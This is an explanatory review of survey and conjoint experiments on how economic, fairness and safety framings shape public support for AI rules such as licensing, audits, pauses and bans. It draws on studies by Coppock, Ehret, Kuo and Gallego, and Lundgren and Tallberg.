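# How growth, fairness and safety framings affect public support for AI rules

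## Framing, AI rules and how support is measured

Framing means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out over the others. Political scientists have studied it for decades because people often judge the same policy differently depending on which of its consequences they have in mind. Politicians, companies and campaigners who argue about rules for artificial intelligence (AI) try to win public support by appealing to national prosperity, the race with China, discrimination and corporate power, or accidents and the loss of human control. Surveys can test whether these appeals work, but the results need careful reading because "framing" and "regulation" each have several meanings, and chance affects results from a sample of a thousand people more than most readers would guess.

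### One rule, several arguments

Supporters can give different reasons for the same rule without changing its wording. For example, a rule might require AI companies to have an outside body test each powerful new system before release. A supporter making the growth case might say that hospitals and banks will not buy software they cannot trust, so the tests will win the industry customers. The fairness case might be that a company selling a program to sort job applicants should not be the only judge of whether the program turns away women. The safety case might be that a system able to help somebody build a biological weapon should not reach the public until someone outside the company has checked for that ability.

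Growth-first framing presents AI policy as a question of prosperity, innovation or national lead. Growth-first messages that promise benefits such as cures, cheaper goods and higher incomes use abundance framing. Those that present rules as deciding whether a country or its firms stay ahead of rivals, usually China, use competitiveness framing. Fairness-first framing presents AI policy as a question of who gains and who loses, including discrimination, workers' losses and the power of large companies. Safety framing presents a rule as protection against accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

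Growth arguments can be made for or against AI rules. Opponents often argue that testing takes months, which costs money, and that a start-up that cannot afford lawyers may move abroad or never start. But the argument about hospitals and banks is also a growth argument. If distrust keeps people from using AI, a rule that earns their trust will speed up adoption. So when a growth message lowers support for a rule in an experiment, the researchers have tested the claim that rules are costly, but not the claim that rules build trust. Fairness and safety arguments can also be made on either side. A small firm can complain that licensing favours the giants that can pay for it, and a general worried about safety can oppose a pause by arguing that a hostile country would ignore it.

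Scholars disagree about what counts as a "frame". Druckman (2001) observed that "frame" and "framing" "typically evade precise and consistent definition", and attributed this to the many fields that use them, from the study of juries to the study of foreign policy. The relevant sense for AI rules is what political scientists call an emphasis frame, which stresses one aspect of an issue over others.

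How is a change of stress supposed to change an opinion? Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, set out the usual theory as a weighted sum. A person's answer to a survey question is

Y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where each c is a consideration the person holds and each w is the weight that consideration carries at the moment of answering. In Coppock's example, somebody who has read nothing beforehand answers with 0.5·A + 0.2·B. After reading a frame that stresses A, the same person answers with 0.8·A + 0.2·B. New information works differently. It leaves the old weights alone and adds a consideration, giving 0.5·A + 0.2·B + 0.3·C.

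Suppose A is the danger of AI accidents, which raises support for rules, and B is the cost to business, which lowers it. A message that only reminds people that accidents are dangerous increases the weight they give to A, while a message about an accident they had never heard of adds a new consideration, C. Coppock grants that real messages usually do some of both, but the difference matters a good deal for how long an effect lasts.

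### What each rule would demand of a company

Five kinds of rule come up again and again in surveys about AI, and they differ greatly in what they would cost a developer.

| Rule | What a company would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get the government's permission before building or releasing certain systems | Go ahead once it holds the licence |
| Audits | Let an independent party examine its systems or its conduct, and give that party the access it needs | Release its systems, unless the law makes release depend on the result |
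| Mandatory standards | Take the safety and security measures that the law sets out, or face penalties | Build and release without asking anyone first |
| Pause | Stop developing systems above some level of capability for a time | Work on weaker systems, and resume when the pause ends |
| Ban | Stop developing the systems in question, with no set end | Build only what falls outside the ban |

Real laws often combine licences, audits and mandatory standards. A licence may depend on passing an audit, and a mandatory standard may require little more than commissioning one. An audit requirement is weak if nobody has to act on the findings, but it comes close to licensing if the audit can block a release.

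Many polls measure support for AI regulation only in general terms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in seven countries, measured agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from one to seven. Respondents were broadly in favour. But someone who wants a yearly audit, someone who wants a ban and someone with no particular rule in mind could all answer seven.

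### Four things that go by the name of framing

Most people picture a framing experiment as a test of a persuasive message. Researchers show one group a paragraph arguing, for example, that AI could escape human control, while another group reads nothing or an unrelated text. Both groups then answer the same question about licensing. If their answers differ by more than chance would allow, the paragraph moved opinion.

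A survey question can also contain a trade-off. For example, a pollster might ask people which is closer to their view, that government should make AI safe even if this slows innovation, or that it should protect innovation even if some risks remain. This forced choice shows which value people put first when told that the two conflict, but people who think good rules would help the industry can't express that view. Because everyone usually gets the same wording, the result doesn't show whether any argument would change people's priorities.

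Measured support also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. If the choice is between mandatory standards and no rules at all, many people who would like AI development to stop will pick the standards, because that option is closer to what they want. If the poll adds a ban, some of them will choose it instead, and support for the standards will fall although nobody has changed their mind. Question-writers can make the same policy look moderate or radical by choosing which options to list beside it. This matters most for polls on pauses and bans.

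A conjoint experiment varies the proposal itself. People see descriptions of possible policies, usually two side by side, and choose between them, often several times. Researchers randomly assign each feature of a policy, such as who enforces it, how strict it is and what it covers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* applies this design to AI rules and reports results both overall and for separate areas of AI use. A common summary is the marginal mean, which is how often people choose proposals with a given feature, averaged over all the other features. When people choose between two proposals, the average across all proposals is 50%, because they choose one from each pair. A feature with a marginal mean of 58% therefore makes people more likely to choose a proposal, while one at 42% makes them less likely to.

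A figure like the 58% does not measure the level of public support, because people who dislike both proposals still have to pick one. If proposals with independent audits do well, that shows people like audits, but only an experiment with persuasive messages can show whether arguing for audits would win over opponents.

### Why random assignment matters

In the seven-country data from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, and so are people who know more about AI. Warning people about the risks may raise support, but the correlation between perceived risk and support can't establish that. Cautious people may both fear AI and favour rules for every new technology. Or people may hear politicians call for rules and infer that there must be something to be afraid of.

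Comparing two polls does not tell us much about the effect of framing. If 70% back a rule in a poll that mentions safety and 55% back it in a poll that mentions innovation, the gap may come from the wording, but it may also come from the date, how the pollster recruited respondents, the preceding questions, or whether "not sure" was an option. Asking people which argument they find most convincing mostly reveals which one suits the opinion they already hold.

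Random assignment removes these rival explanations. If a computer decides at random who reads the safety paragraph, the two groups will be alike, on average, in party, age, education, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference in support between the groups then comes from the text or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

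Random assignment still leaves some questions open. Suppose that 60% support a rule after a safety message and 50% after a growth message, and no group went without a message. The safety message may have raised support by ten points, the growth message may have lowered it by ten, or both may have contributed to the gap. Only a control group can show which. If the safety message also quotes a famous scientist and cites an alarming statistic, the experiment measures the combined effect and cannot isolate the effect of the frame. Respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to hear and answer accordingly, a possibility Coppock discusses in explaining why effects might fade. Random assignment also doesn't make the sample representative of the country.

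### How much chance is left

The size of the luck follows from a short formula. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, with support near a share p in both, the difference between them is uncertain by about

1.96 × √( p(1−p)/n₁ + p(1−p)/n₂ )

either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Put in 1,000 people per group and support near 50%, and the part under the root is 0.00025 + 0.00025 = 0.0005. Its square root is 0.0224, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. Newspapers usually print a margin of about three points for a poll of 1,000, but that margin belongs to one percentage standing alone. A difference between two groups carries the uncertainty of both.

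A message that appears to raise support from 50% to 53% in an experiment with 2,000 people may have had no effect, or it may have raised support by seven points.

Estimates for a single party are much less precise. If each group of 1,000 contains 200 Republicans, the same calculation gives 9.8 points for Republicans alone. If a message really raises Republican support by five points, which would be a respectable effect in politics, an experiment of this size will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. Otherwise, the researchers will report no significant effect on Republicans, and a careless reader will conclude that Republicans cannot be moved.

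With a sample this small, the experiment will detect the true five-point effect only one time in six. When it does, the estimate will be about twice the true effect or more, because a difference must be nearly ten points to pass the test.

They also produce false positives. A team that tests an ineffective message on three party groups and four policies makes 12 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%.

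A subtler mistake is to conclude that a message works on only one party because its effect is statistically significant in that party and not in the other. If a fairness message raises support by 11 points among Democrats and eight among Republicans, with 200 people from each party in each group, only the effect on Democrats is statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is three points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the data are consistent with a message that works equally well on both parties, or better on Republicans.

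These figures are a best case, because weighting respondents to match the population usually adds some uncertainty. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. In a conjoint experiment each person makes several choices, which helps reduce the margin, but analysts have to allow for the similarity between one person's choices.

### What happens when frames meet

In most framing experiments, each person reads a single message with no opposing one, whereas in politics people hear competing arguments. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman built their work around this difference. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they exposed people to different mixtures of arguments on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Frames still influenced opinion when they competed, but their influence changed.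 It depended mostly on how strong people found a frame's argument and much less on how often they encountered it, and repetition did not make a weak frame persuasive.

*Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis by Amsalem and Zoizner of 138 framing experiments on political subjects, found that frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes when people saw them in isolation, small effects when frames competed, and negligible effects on behavior. The effect of a single message in an AI experiment is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of its effect in a campaign where industry and its critics are both buying advertisements.

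Framing may have even less effect when an issue is hotly disputed. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment in Switzerland during a fiercely contested referendum on immigration. Voters responded to arguments and party cues (signals that a party holds a position) by falling back on their existing party attachments, whichever side the argument supported. AI licensing is a very different case, because many people have yet to form a view on it. This gives reason to expect larger framing effects on AI rules than the Swiss experiment found, and to expect them to shrink if the parties take opposing positions.

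The timing of opposing messages also affects opinion. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages on topics including the Patriot Act (the US surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001) and varied the interval between them. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought the matter through when they first met it held on to their first opinion.

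### How fast the effects fade

Before Coppock's study, the evidence on whether framing effects fade was mixed. In one experiment he cites, support for regulating hog farms was 24 points higher among people who read a news story in favour of it than among those who read a story against it, and the gap was still 25 points three weeks later. In another, people became more cynical after reading "strategic" news about the enlargement of the European Union, but the effect had almost gone within a week.

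Coppock ran 18 experiments, most of them repeats of earlier ones, and asked the same people the same questions about ten days later without showing them the message again. He measured persistence as the effect at the second interview divided by the effect at the first. Across all 18 experiments, this ratio was 44%, so a little more than half of the average effect had disappeared.

The share of the effect that lasted varied widely around the average. He had sorted the treatments beforehand by whether they mainly reminded people of something or mainly told them something new. Those he expected to fade fast kept 18% of their effect, an intermediate group kept 34%, and those he expected to last kept 58%. At the high extreme, people who saw research on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of the change. At the low extreme was a gun-control experiment in which the question stressed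 either public safety or individual rights. The choice of frame had a strong immediate effect, which was undetectable ten days later. Bigger effects did not last longer than smaller ones.

These results have limitations. Coppock sorted the experiments himself and says that others might sort them differently, though he registered his predictions for ten of them in advance. Fifteen of the 18 experiments used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He also chose several of the original experiments because they had produced large, clear effects, so the 44% survival rate applies to messages that worked initially.

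Longer arguments seem to do better than slogans. In one of the 18 experiments, people read a newspaper opinion piece, and Coppock surveyed them a third time. The effect was 52% of its original size after ten days and 50% after thirty, which suggests a quick drop and then a plateau. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that such pieces shifted opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shifts lasted at least a month. An opinion piece gives most readers facts and reasons they have not met before, whereas a sentence inserted into a poll question about AI is much more like the gun-control frame.

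*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes a panel of 2,588 people who received either one message about climate change or three, and then answered questions for up to ten weeks. After a week, 32% of the effect remained among people who had received one message and 83% among those who had received three, although three messages had moved people no further than one. By the eighth week the advantage had vanished and only 6–8% of people were still persuaded. The effect faded much more than in the opinion-piece experiment, where it levelled off, perhaps partly because people constantly hear about climate change from both sides. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of studies that followed people over time, supports this explanation. Most of the studies found effects beyond the first exposure, but durability depended heavily on whether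 people also met competing frames.

Campaigners would most like to know what months of steady repetition do, but sample size is again a problem. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people read or watched partisan news and answered follow-up questions later. The effect of one short article or clip could last up to a week. The researchers concluded that detecting the added effect of a second article or clip would take an unrealistic number of respondents, and that detecting whether this added effect differs between parts of the population would take even more.

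## Economic gain against ethical concerns: an experiment in five countries

Campaigners who warn that an AI rule will cost jobs assume that voters care about jobs, and those who warn that a hiring program turns away women assume that voters care about discrimination. When voters hear both arguments, the result depends on how they weigh the two concerns. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, tried to measure those weights with a 2019 conjoint experiment on 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China. Ehret wanted to know whether people would prohibit AI systems because the systems are unethical, because they cost jobs, or for both reasons.

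Ordinary polls cannot separate these motives, because a system that puts people out of work may also discriminate against them, and somebody who wants it banned could be objecting to either fault. Random assignment separates the two faults, because some systems then have only one or the other.

### Choosing which system to ban

Each respondent saw two AI systems side by side in a table and had to say which should be prohibited. They did this five times, with new systems each time. The questionnaire called the systems "algorithms" and described each by seven features.

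| Feature | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | Four degrees of risk, from none to a significant risk that the respondent and people like them would lose their jobs |
| New jobs | None, or new jobs in labour-intensive work, capital-intensive work or both |
| Privacy | Takes data without consent, takes it with consent, or lets users decide which data it takes |
| Transparency | Three levels, from easy to explain to impossible for anybody to understand |
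| Discrimination | Several degrees, starting from a socially neutral system |
| Choices the system makes | Three levels, depending on whether it weighs humans against things such as money |
| Area of use | Different settings, such as law or factory work |

Ehret illustrates the dilemma with two workplace programs. One makes a firm more productive, so the firm hires more people, but it also sends outsiders reports on the workers without their consent. The other asks for consent first, but the firm uses the productivity gain to replace the workers. Most people will dislike something about each program, and having to ban one forces them to decide which fault is worse.

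Because respondents had to ban one system from each pair, their choices can't show how many people want AI systems banned at all. Ehret therefore also asked them to rate their approval of each system on a seven-point scale, and the ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices.

### How much each feature counted

Ehret reports average marginal component effects. Each is the difference between two marginal means, that is, how much more often people ban systems with a given feature than systems with the comparison feature, averaged over everything else in the table. The main effects are listed below in percentage points, with a plus sign meaning that people were more likely to ban the system.

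| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment, compared with none | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs, compared with none | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | about 0 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

Some of these numbers need qualification. The Indian unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk, one level below the highest. The effects of new jobs in India and of data-taking in China are statistically significant only at a looser threshold (a 10% chance of a false positive instead of the usual 5%), and the effects of discrimination in China and India aren't significant even at that level. Ehret gives −3 for data-taking in Chile but also reports a 22-point gap between Chile and Germany, which would put Chile at about zero.

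Chance could also explain some of the differences between countries. If the 932 people were spread evenly, each country had about 186 of them, who judged some 1,860 systems. A feature with four levels then appears about 465 times at each level, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The margin for a gap between two countries is about nine points. So Germans probably do mind discriminatory AI more than Indians do (17 points against two), but the sample is too small to tell whether Chileans mind it more than Indians do (nine points against two).

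Even so, Ehret's main question has a fairly clear answer: both economic and ethical concerns affect people's views in all five countries, though some ethical features had little effect in some of them. Job losses still counted against a system when respondents could see whether it was fair, private and easy to understand, so worries about unemployment are at least partly separate from ethical ones. Job gains and job losses also swayed respondents by strikingly similar amounts. A German who read that a system would do both was only about two points more likely to ban it, even though the losses would fall on the respondent and people like them, while the new jobs would go to society at large.

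### Can new jobs pay for unfairness?

If the effects are simply added up, economic gains can partly offset ethical concerns. In Germany, creating jobs lowers a system's chance of being banned by 13 points, while discrimination raises it by 17, so the jobs offset about three-quarters of the effect of discrimination. In the United Kingdom, creating jobs lowers the chance by 14 points, which more than offsets discrimination (10 points) and exactly offsets taking data without consent (14 points), but not both together.

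Ehret's effects can be used to compare two hypothetical systems. The unfair system discriminates and takes personal data without consent, but it creates new jobs and threatens nobody's work. The fair system treats everyone alike and leaves users in charge of their data, but it creates no jobs and puts people like the respondent at high risk of losing theirs. Each system's score is the sum of its effects, measured from a system with none of these faults or benefits. The gap between the two scores gives the share of people who would ban the unfair system if they had to choose.

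| Country | Unfair but profitable | Fair but costly | Share who would ban the unfair system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 22 + 17 − 13 = +26 | +15 | 61% |
| UK | 14 + 10 − 14 = +10 | +11 | 49% |
| India | 8 + 2 − 7 = +3 | +7 | 46% |
| China | 9 + 4 − 13 = 0 | +7 | 43% |
| Chile | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 | +11 | 39% |

Each share rests on four estimates and is therefore uncertain by about 12 points, so the difference between 49% and 43% is too small to read much into. But the table suggests that outside Germany, an AI system with two serious ethical faults could compete for public support with one that has no such faults but destroys jobs.

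The unfair system does worse in Ehret's own predictions because Ehret's version of it also makes judgements between humans and money, and nobody can understand how it works. The fair system makes no such judgements and is easy to understand. Even with new jobs and little risk of unemployment, the unfair system was no less likely than average to be banned in any of the five countries. In Germany it was more likely than average to be banned, and probably in the United Kingdom too. Even in the worst economic case, with high unemployment risk and no new jobs, the fair system was less likely than average to be banned in Germany and about as likely as average in the other four countries.

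Ehret's conclusion that the ethical damage "vastly outweighs" the economic benefit is too strong as a general claim. The comparison sets four ethical faults at their worst against two economic benefits, which favors the side with more items in the table. In the smaller sum above, with two faults, the two sides are nearly even in the United Kingdom.

Ehret's predictions add the effects together, which assumes that new jobs help a discriminatory system exactly as much as they help a fair one. Many people may not think that way. Some may reject any discriminatory system however many jobs it creates, while others may care only about the jobs. On average, this mix of people would give much the same results as a population in which everyone weighs both. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to estimate the effect of new jobs separately for fair and discriminatory systems, and 186 people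 per country is too few to do that well.

### Where countries differed, and where uses of AI did not

Ehret found no strong evidence that the effect of job creation varied between the five countries, and Germans were only slightly more worried about unemployment than Indians and Chinese. Responses to ethical concerns differed more. Taking data without consent mattered far more to Germans than to Chileans, Indians or Chinese, with gaps of 13 to 22 points, and the gaps between Britons and the same three groups were similar. Discrimination followed a similar pattern. So did transparency to some extent, though Chileans, like Germans and Britons, disliked systems that are hard to understand.

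Ehret had predicted something like this from Ronald Inglehart's theory that people in richer societies give more weight to values beyond material security. The data are consistent with that theory but also with other explanations. Ehret mentions China's social credit system and the idea that Germans are culturally more averse to uncertainty. Differences between the samples could also explain the results. All the respondents came from online panels or small-task websites that people join by choice. The Indian respondents were mostly young, urban, educated men, with an average age of about 28, compared with 47 in Chile, and there is no demographic information on the Chinese respondents. Even with perfect samples, five countries would be too few to test a theory about national wealth.

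The area in which a system was used made no significant difference. Ehret included it as a control and made no prediction about it. Effects were weak even for combinations that might be expected to draw harsh judgments, such as a surveillance system that makes choices between humans and things. This may be due more to the experiment's design than to public opinion. The area of use was one row among seven, and respondents who had just read that they would lose their job to a system may not have paid it much attention.

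*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, which asked 2,357 US adults which occupations AI should take over. Allwork.Space (2026), in *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study*, reported that respondents would hand over 30% of jobs to AI as it is now, and 58% if it were faster, cheaper and more capable than people. They still strongly resisted giving it work that depends on trust, care and human meaning. Better performance therefore increases acceptance much more in some occupations than in others, a difference that an average over all uses would hide.

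*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans on what they want from companies that adjust the output of AI systems. Accuracy and safety got the most support in both countries. Correcting bias got less, particularly in Germany, even though discrimination counted most against a system there in Ehret's experiment. The two results are compatible, because people can object to a machine that discriminates without wanting a company to alter its output for the sake of fairness. A fairness message may therefore do better in Germany if it focuses on the discrimination rather than the remedy.

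### Cheaper goods, better services and firm refusals

Ehret's economic features were all about jobs. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) added prices and found that they mattered more. They questioned about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a firm that introduces labour-saving technology. One group read a news article that mentioned only lost jobs and lower wages. Another read about gains and losses in general terms, and a third saw tables with specific changes in prices, staff and pay. People who read about gains as well as losses thought the firm's decision fairer, especially if the gains were vague. Among the changes in the tables, a price cut of 20 to 50% did the most to make automation seem fair.

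But this did not change what people wanted the government to do. Support for eight responses, from retraining to a tax on automation, was about the same in all three groups, and retraining was the most popular. Lower prices can therefore persuade people that a company has behaved fairly without weakening their support for rules. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, repeated the comparison of jobs and prices for generative AI and offshoring with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Prices mattered at least as much as jobs in every scenario.

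Evidence from public services is mixed on whether people will accept ethical faults in return for benefits. In two German conjoint experiments on algorithms for policing and health care, with over 3,000 participants, *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* found that people would give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. They were less willing to give up fairness between groups. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* studied online advertising that encourages Californians to apply for food assistance. It found broad support for making sure that Spanish speakers get their proportionate share, even if fewer people enrolled overall. Perhaps people see transparency as a means to good decisions, which they can do without if the decisions are good, but see a fair share as part of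 the result they want.

Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose the four uses of AI they were asked about, but most of those who did said that their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. If they are right about themselves, ethical concerns override any benefit for a minority of the public. But they were predicting their own reactions with nothing at stake, and in Magistro's experiments judgements moved when participants read about the benefits.

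### From judging a system to judging a rule

Ehret's experiment varies the AI system but not the arguments about rules, so it can't show that telling Germans about discrimination would raise their support for audits, or that an advertisement about lost growth would lower it. Another limit is that the experiment dates from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so few respondents can have had anything like today's experience of using AI.

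In *Public Support for technology regulation* (2023), Alexander Kuo and Aina Gallego tested how economic and worker-protection arguments affect support for regulation. They surveyed 3,500 people in each of five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland) about six proposals, such as giving workers more power over whether their employer adopts a new technology. A control group saw only the proposal. Others also read that it could protect threatened workers, that it could slow growth and make the country less competitive (for some proposals, raise prices or worsen services), or both. The economic warning lowered support by more than the worker-protection argument raised it. When people read both, the two effects added up to a net drop in support.

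That looks like the reverse of Ehret's result, where fairness held up well against money, but the two experiments compared different things. Ehret's ethical faults included discrimination and taking data in secret, while Kuo and Gallego's fairness argument was a promise to protect certain workers, which most readers may see as a benefit to somebody else. Their economic argument was also about the rule rather than the AI system. People who would not accept an unfair AI system because it creates jobs may still hesitate to support a rule after reading that it will reduce the country's growth.

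The same two researchers, Gallego and Kuo, then studied AI in particular in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, surveying people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. They compared arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government rules, across subjects including privacy, misinformation, security, job losses and discrimination. All three kinds of argument could change support in most countries. In most of the subjects, arguments about the cost of regulation lowered support the most.

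## Safety against innovation: an experiment in seven countries

Governments can write AI rules to protect people from the technology or to help the industry that builds it, and most say they want to do both. In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed 14,239 adults pairs of imaginary proposals and asked them to choose, for the paper *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Some proposals were meant to strengthen safety and others to strengthen innovation. The participants lived in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They preferred safety overall, but the margin ranged from 22 points in the United Kingdom to one in China.

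### What respondents compared

Every proposal had three features, each with two possible versions.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would write it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| At what level it would apply | National | International |

A respondent might see a national rule, written by the government to strengthen safety, next to an international rule, written by technology firms to strengthen innovation. The respondent picked one rule and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each person judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

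"Innovation" is a vaguer word than "safety", and people might pass it over simply because they cannot think of anything concrete it would bring. The researchers tried to prevent this by introducing each subject with a short text that gave both sides. Before the questions on policing, for example, people read that AI might make the police more efficient but might also be biased and invade privacy.

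### What a 12-point gap means

Respondents chose safety proposals 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44% of the time (marginal means), a gap of 12.5 points before rounding. A rule's purpose mattered about four times as much as either of the other two features. Respondents preferred governments to firms by 2.9 points and international rules to national ones by the same amount.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety over innovation. In some pairs both proposals aimed at safety, so one safety proposal won and one lost whatever the respondent thought of safety. These pairs pull safety's average success rate towards 50%. Calculating how often safety beat innovation when the two were paired requires excluding the matching pairs, and therefore knowing how many there were.

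If the computer had drawn the two proposals independently, their purposes would have matched in half of the pairs. But the survey software never showed two identical proposals, which made matches rarer. Three features with two versions each give eight possible proposals, and so 8 × 8 = 64 ways of filling a pair. Eight of these set a proposal beside itself, which leaves 56. The purpose matches in 32 of the original 64, including all eight that the software left out. It therefore matches in 24 of the 56 (43%) and differs in 32 (57%). If W is the share of differing pairs that safety wins, then

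56.25% = (24/56) × 50% + (32/56) × W

which gives W = 61%. With independent draws the same marginal mean would have implied 62.5%. A quick way to convert any gap in this experiment is to add seven-eighths of it to 50%.

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, criticises social scientists for using figures like the 12-point gap to describe what people prefer. Ganter also shows that matching pairs limit how large the gap can be. Here, it could not have exceeded 57 points even if every respondent had always chosen safety, so reading the 12 points on a scale that runs to 100 underestimates the preference. When the choice was between safety and innovation, 61% chose safety and 39% chose innovation, a difference of 22 points.

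However, safety winning 61% of pairs does not mean that 61% of people prefer it. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average effect of a feature can be the opposite of what most people prefer, because people who feel strongly about the feature influence the average more. Suppose 38% of respondents care only about safety and always choose it. The other 62% mildly prefer innovation but care more about who writes the rule and at what level, so they choose based on purpose only when the two proposals agree on both of those features. That happens in a quarter of the pairs that differ in purpose, and they then choose innovation. In the rest, they choose safety half the time. Safety would then win 61% of the pairs although most people preferred innovation. This is an extreme case, and the 62% would have to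 split almost evenly on who should write the rules, since the average preference on that feature is so small.

Some choices had little to do with the proposals. Respondents picked the first-listed proposal 56% of the time, an effect about half as large as that of the safety label. Safety and innovation appeared in each position equally often, so this habit does not distort the result. About 39% of respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions to the end. Random clicking moves every result towards 50%, but excluding these respondents made the preferences only slightly stronger.

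People rated safety proposals only slightly higher than innovation proposals, at about 4.7 and 4.5 on the seven-point scale. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4. When people had to choose, they usually chose safety, but they did not object to rules that would help the industry.

The subject made little difference to this choice. People chose safety in 62% of the differing pairs about warfare, 61% of those about the workplace and 60% of those about policing. The subject had more effect on who people thought should write the rules. They preferred governments for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

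### Strong in Britain, hardly visible in China

The table converts each country's gap into the share of differing pairs that safety won there.

| Country | Gap in favour of safety, in points | Margin of error | Differing pairs won by safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | ±2.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | ±1.4 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | ±1.5 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | ±3.4 | 62% |
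| Brazil | 9.3 | ±1.8 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | ±3.2 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | ±1.4 | 51% |

In India and China the gap is smaller than its margin of error. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the Indian preference as modest and only the Chinese one as statistically insignificant, but in their supplementary analysis both fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The Chinese estimate is precise, so any preference for safety there is almost certainly tiny. The Indian preference could be zero or as large as six points. Only about 107 of the 2,060 Indian respondents had the lowest level of schooling, and the survey company had to count some of them as 17 people each to make the sample resemble the population. Without these weights, both countries' preferences are statistically significant.

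The 12-point average gives each country about the same weight, although nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' people live in India or China. Weighted by population, the average gap would be about five points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about public opinion in Britain, Germany and the United States, but weaker evidence for a worldwide preference.

The researchers suggest that Indians and Chinese care less about the choice because people in countries with large AI sectors and earlier stages of economic development want the growth that technology brings. The data fit this only loosely. China, Brazil and South Africa all belong to the World Bank's upper-middle-income group, yet their gaps are one, nine and 14 points. Optimism about AI may explain more. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that people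 in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. In the seven-country survey, the Chinese were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity.

Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, yet they agreed more strongly than respondents in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 out of 7. They preferred governments to firms as rule-makers by ten points, about eight times their preference for safety over innovation. People in a one-party state may also hesitate to choose firms over the government in an online survey, and random assignment cannot remove that hesitation.

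Brazilians, by contrast, slightly preferred firms to governments. Only Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference, and the other five publics preferred international rules. The American result need not mean distrust of international bodies. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that many Americans trust such bodies to oversee AI, even though they see its development partly as a contest between nations.

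### Elites, ideology and fear

People with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety, by 8.5 points, than people with none of the three. They also had a stronger preference for governments over firms, by a similar amount. The comparison covers 1,632 people with all three characteristics and 6,446 with none, and leaves out people with one or two.

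Part of the 8.5-point gap may come from the mix of countries. In the sample, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese had high incomes by the standards of their country, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. The elite group therefore probably contains more people from countries where people in general care less about safety. Another reason for caution is that the researchers did not plan this comparison, unlike their main tests. If the gap is real, it matters for policy because most people who write AI rules belong to the elite group.

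Left-right ideology made no clear difference. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would be keener on government rules, but found only a modest difference. They measured ideology with three economic questions: whether incomes should be more equal, whether business should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for everyone. In *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) show that the usual effect measure can mislead in comparisons like this, because the apparent difference between groups can change size, and even direction, depending on which version of a feature the analyst treats as the baseline. They recommend comparing marginal means instead, as Lundgren and Tallberg did.

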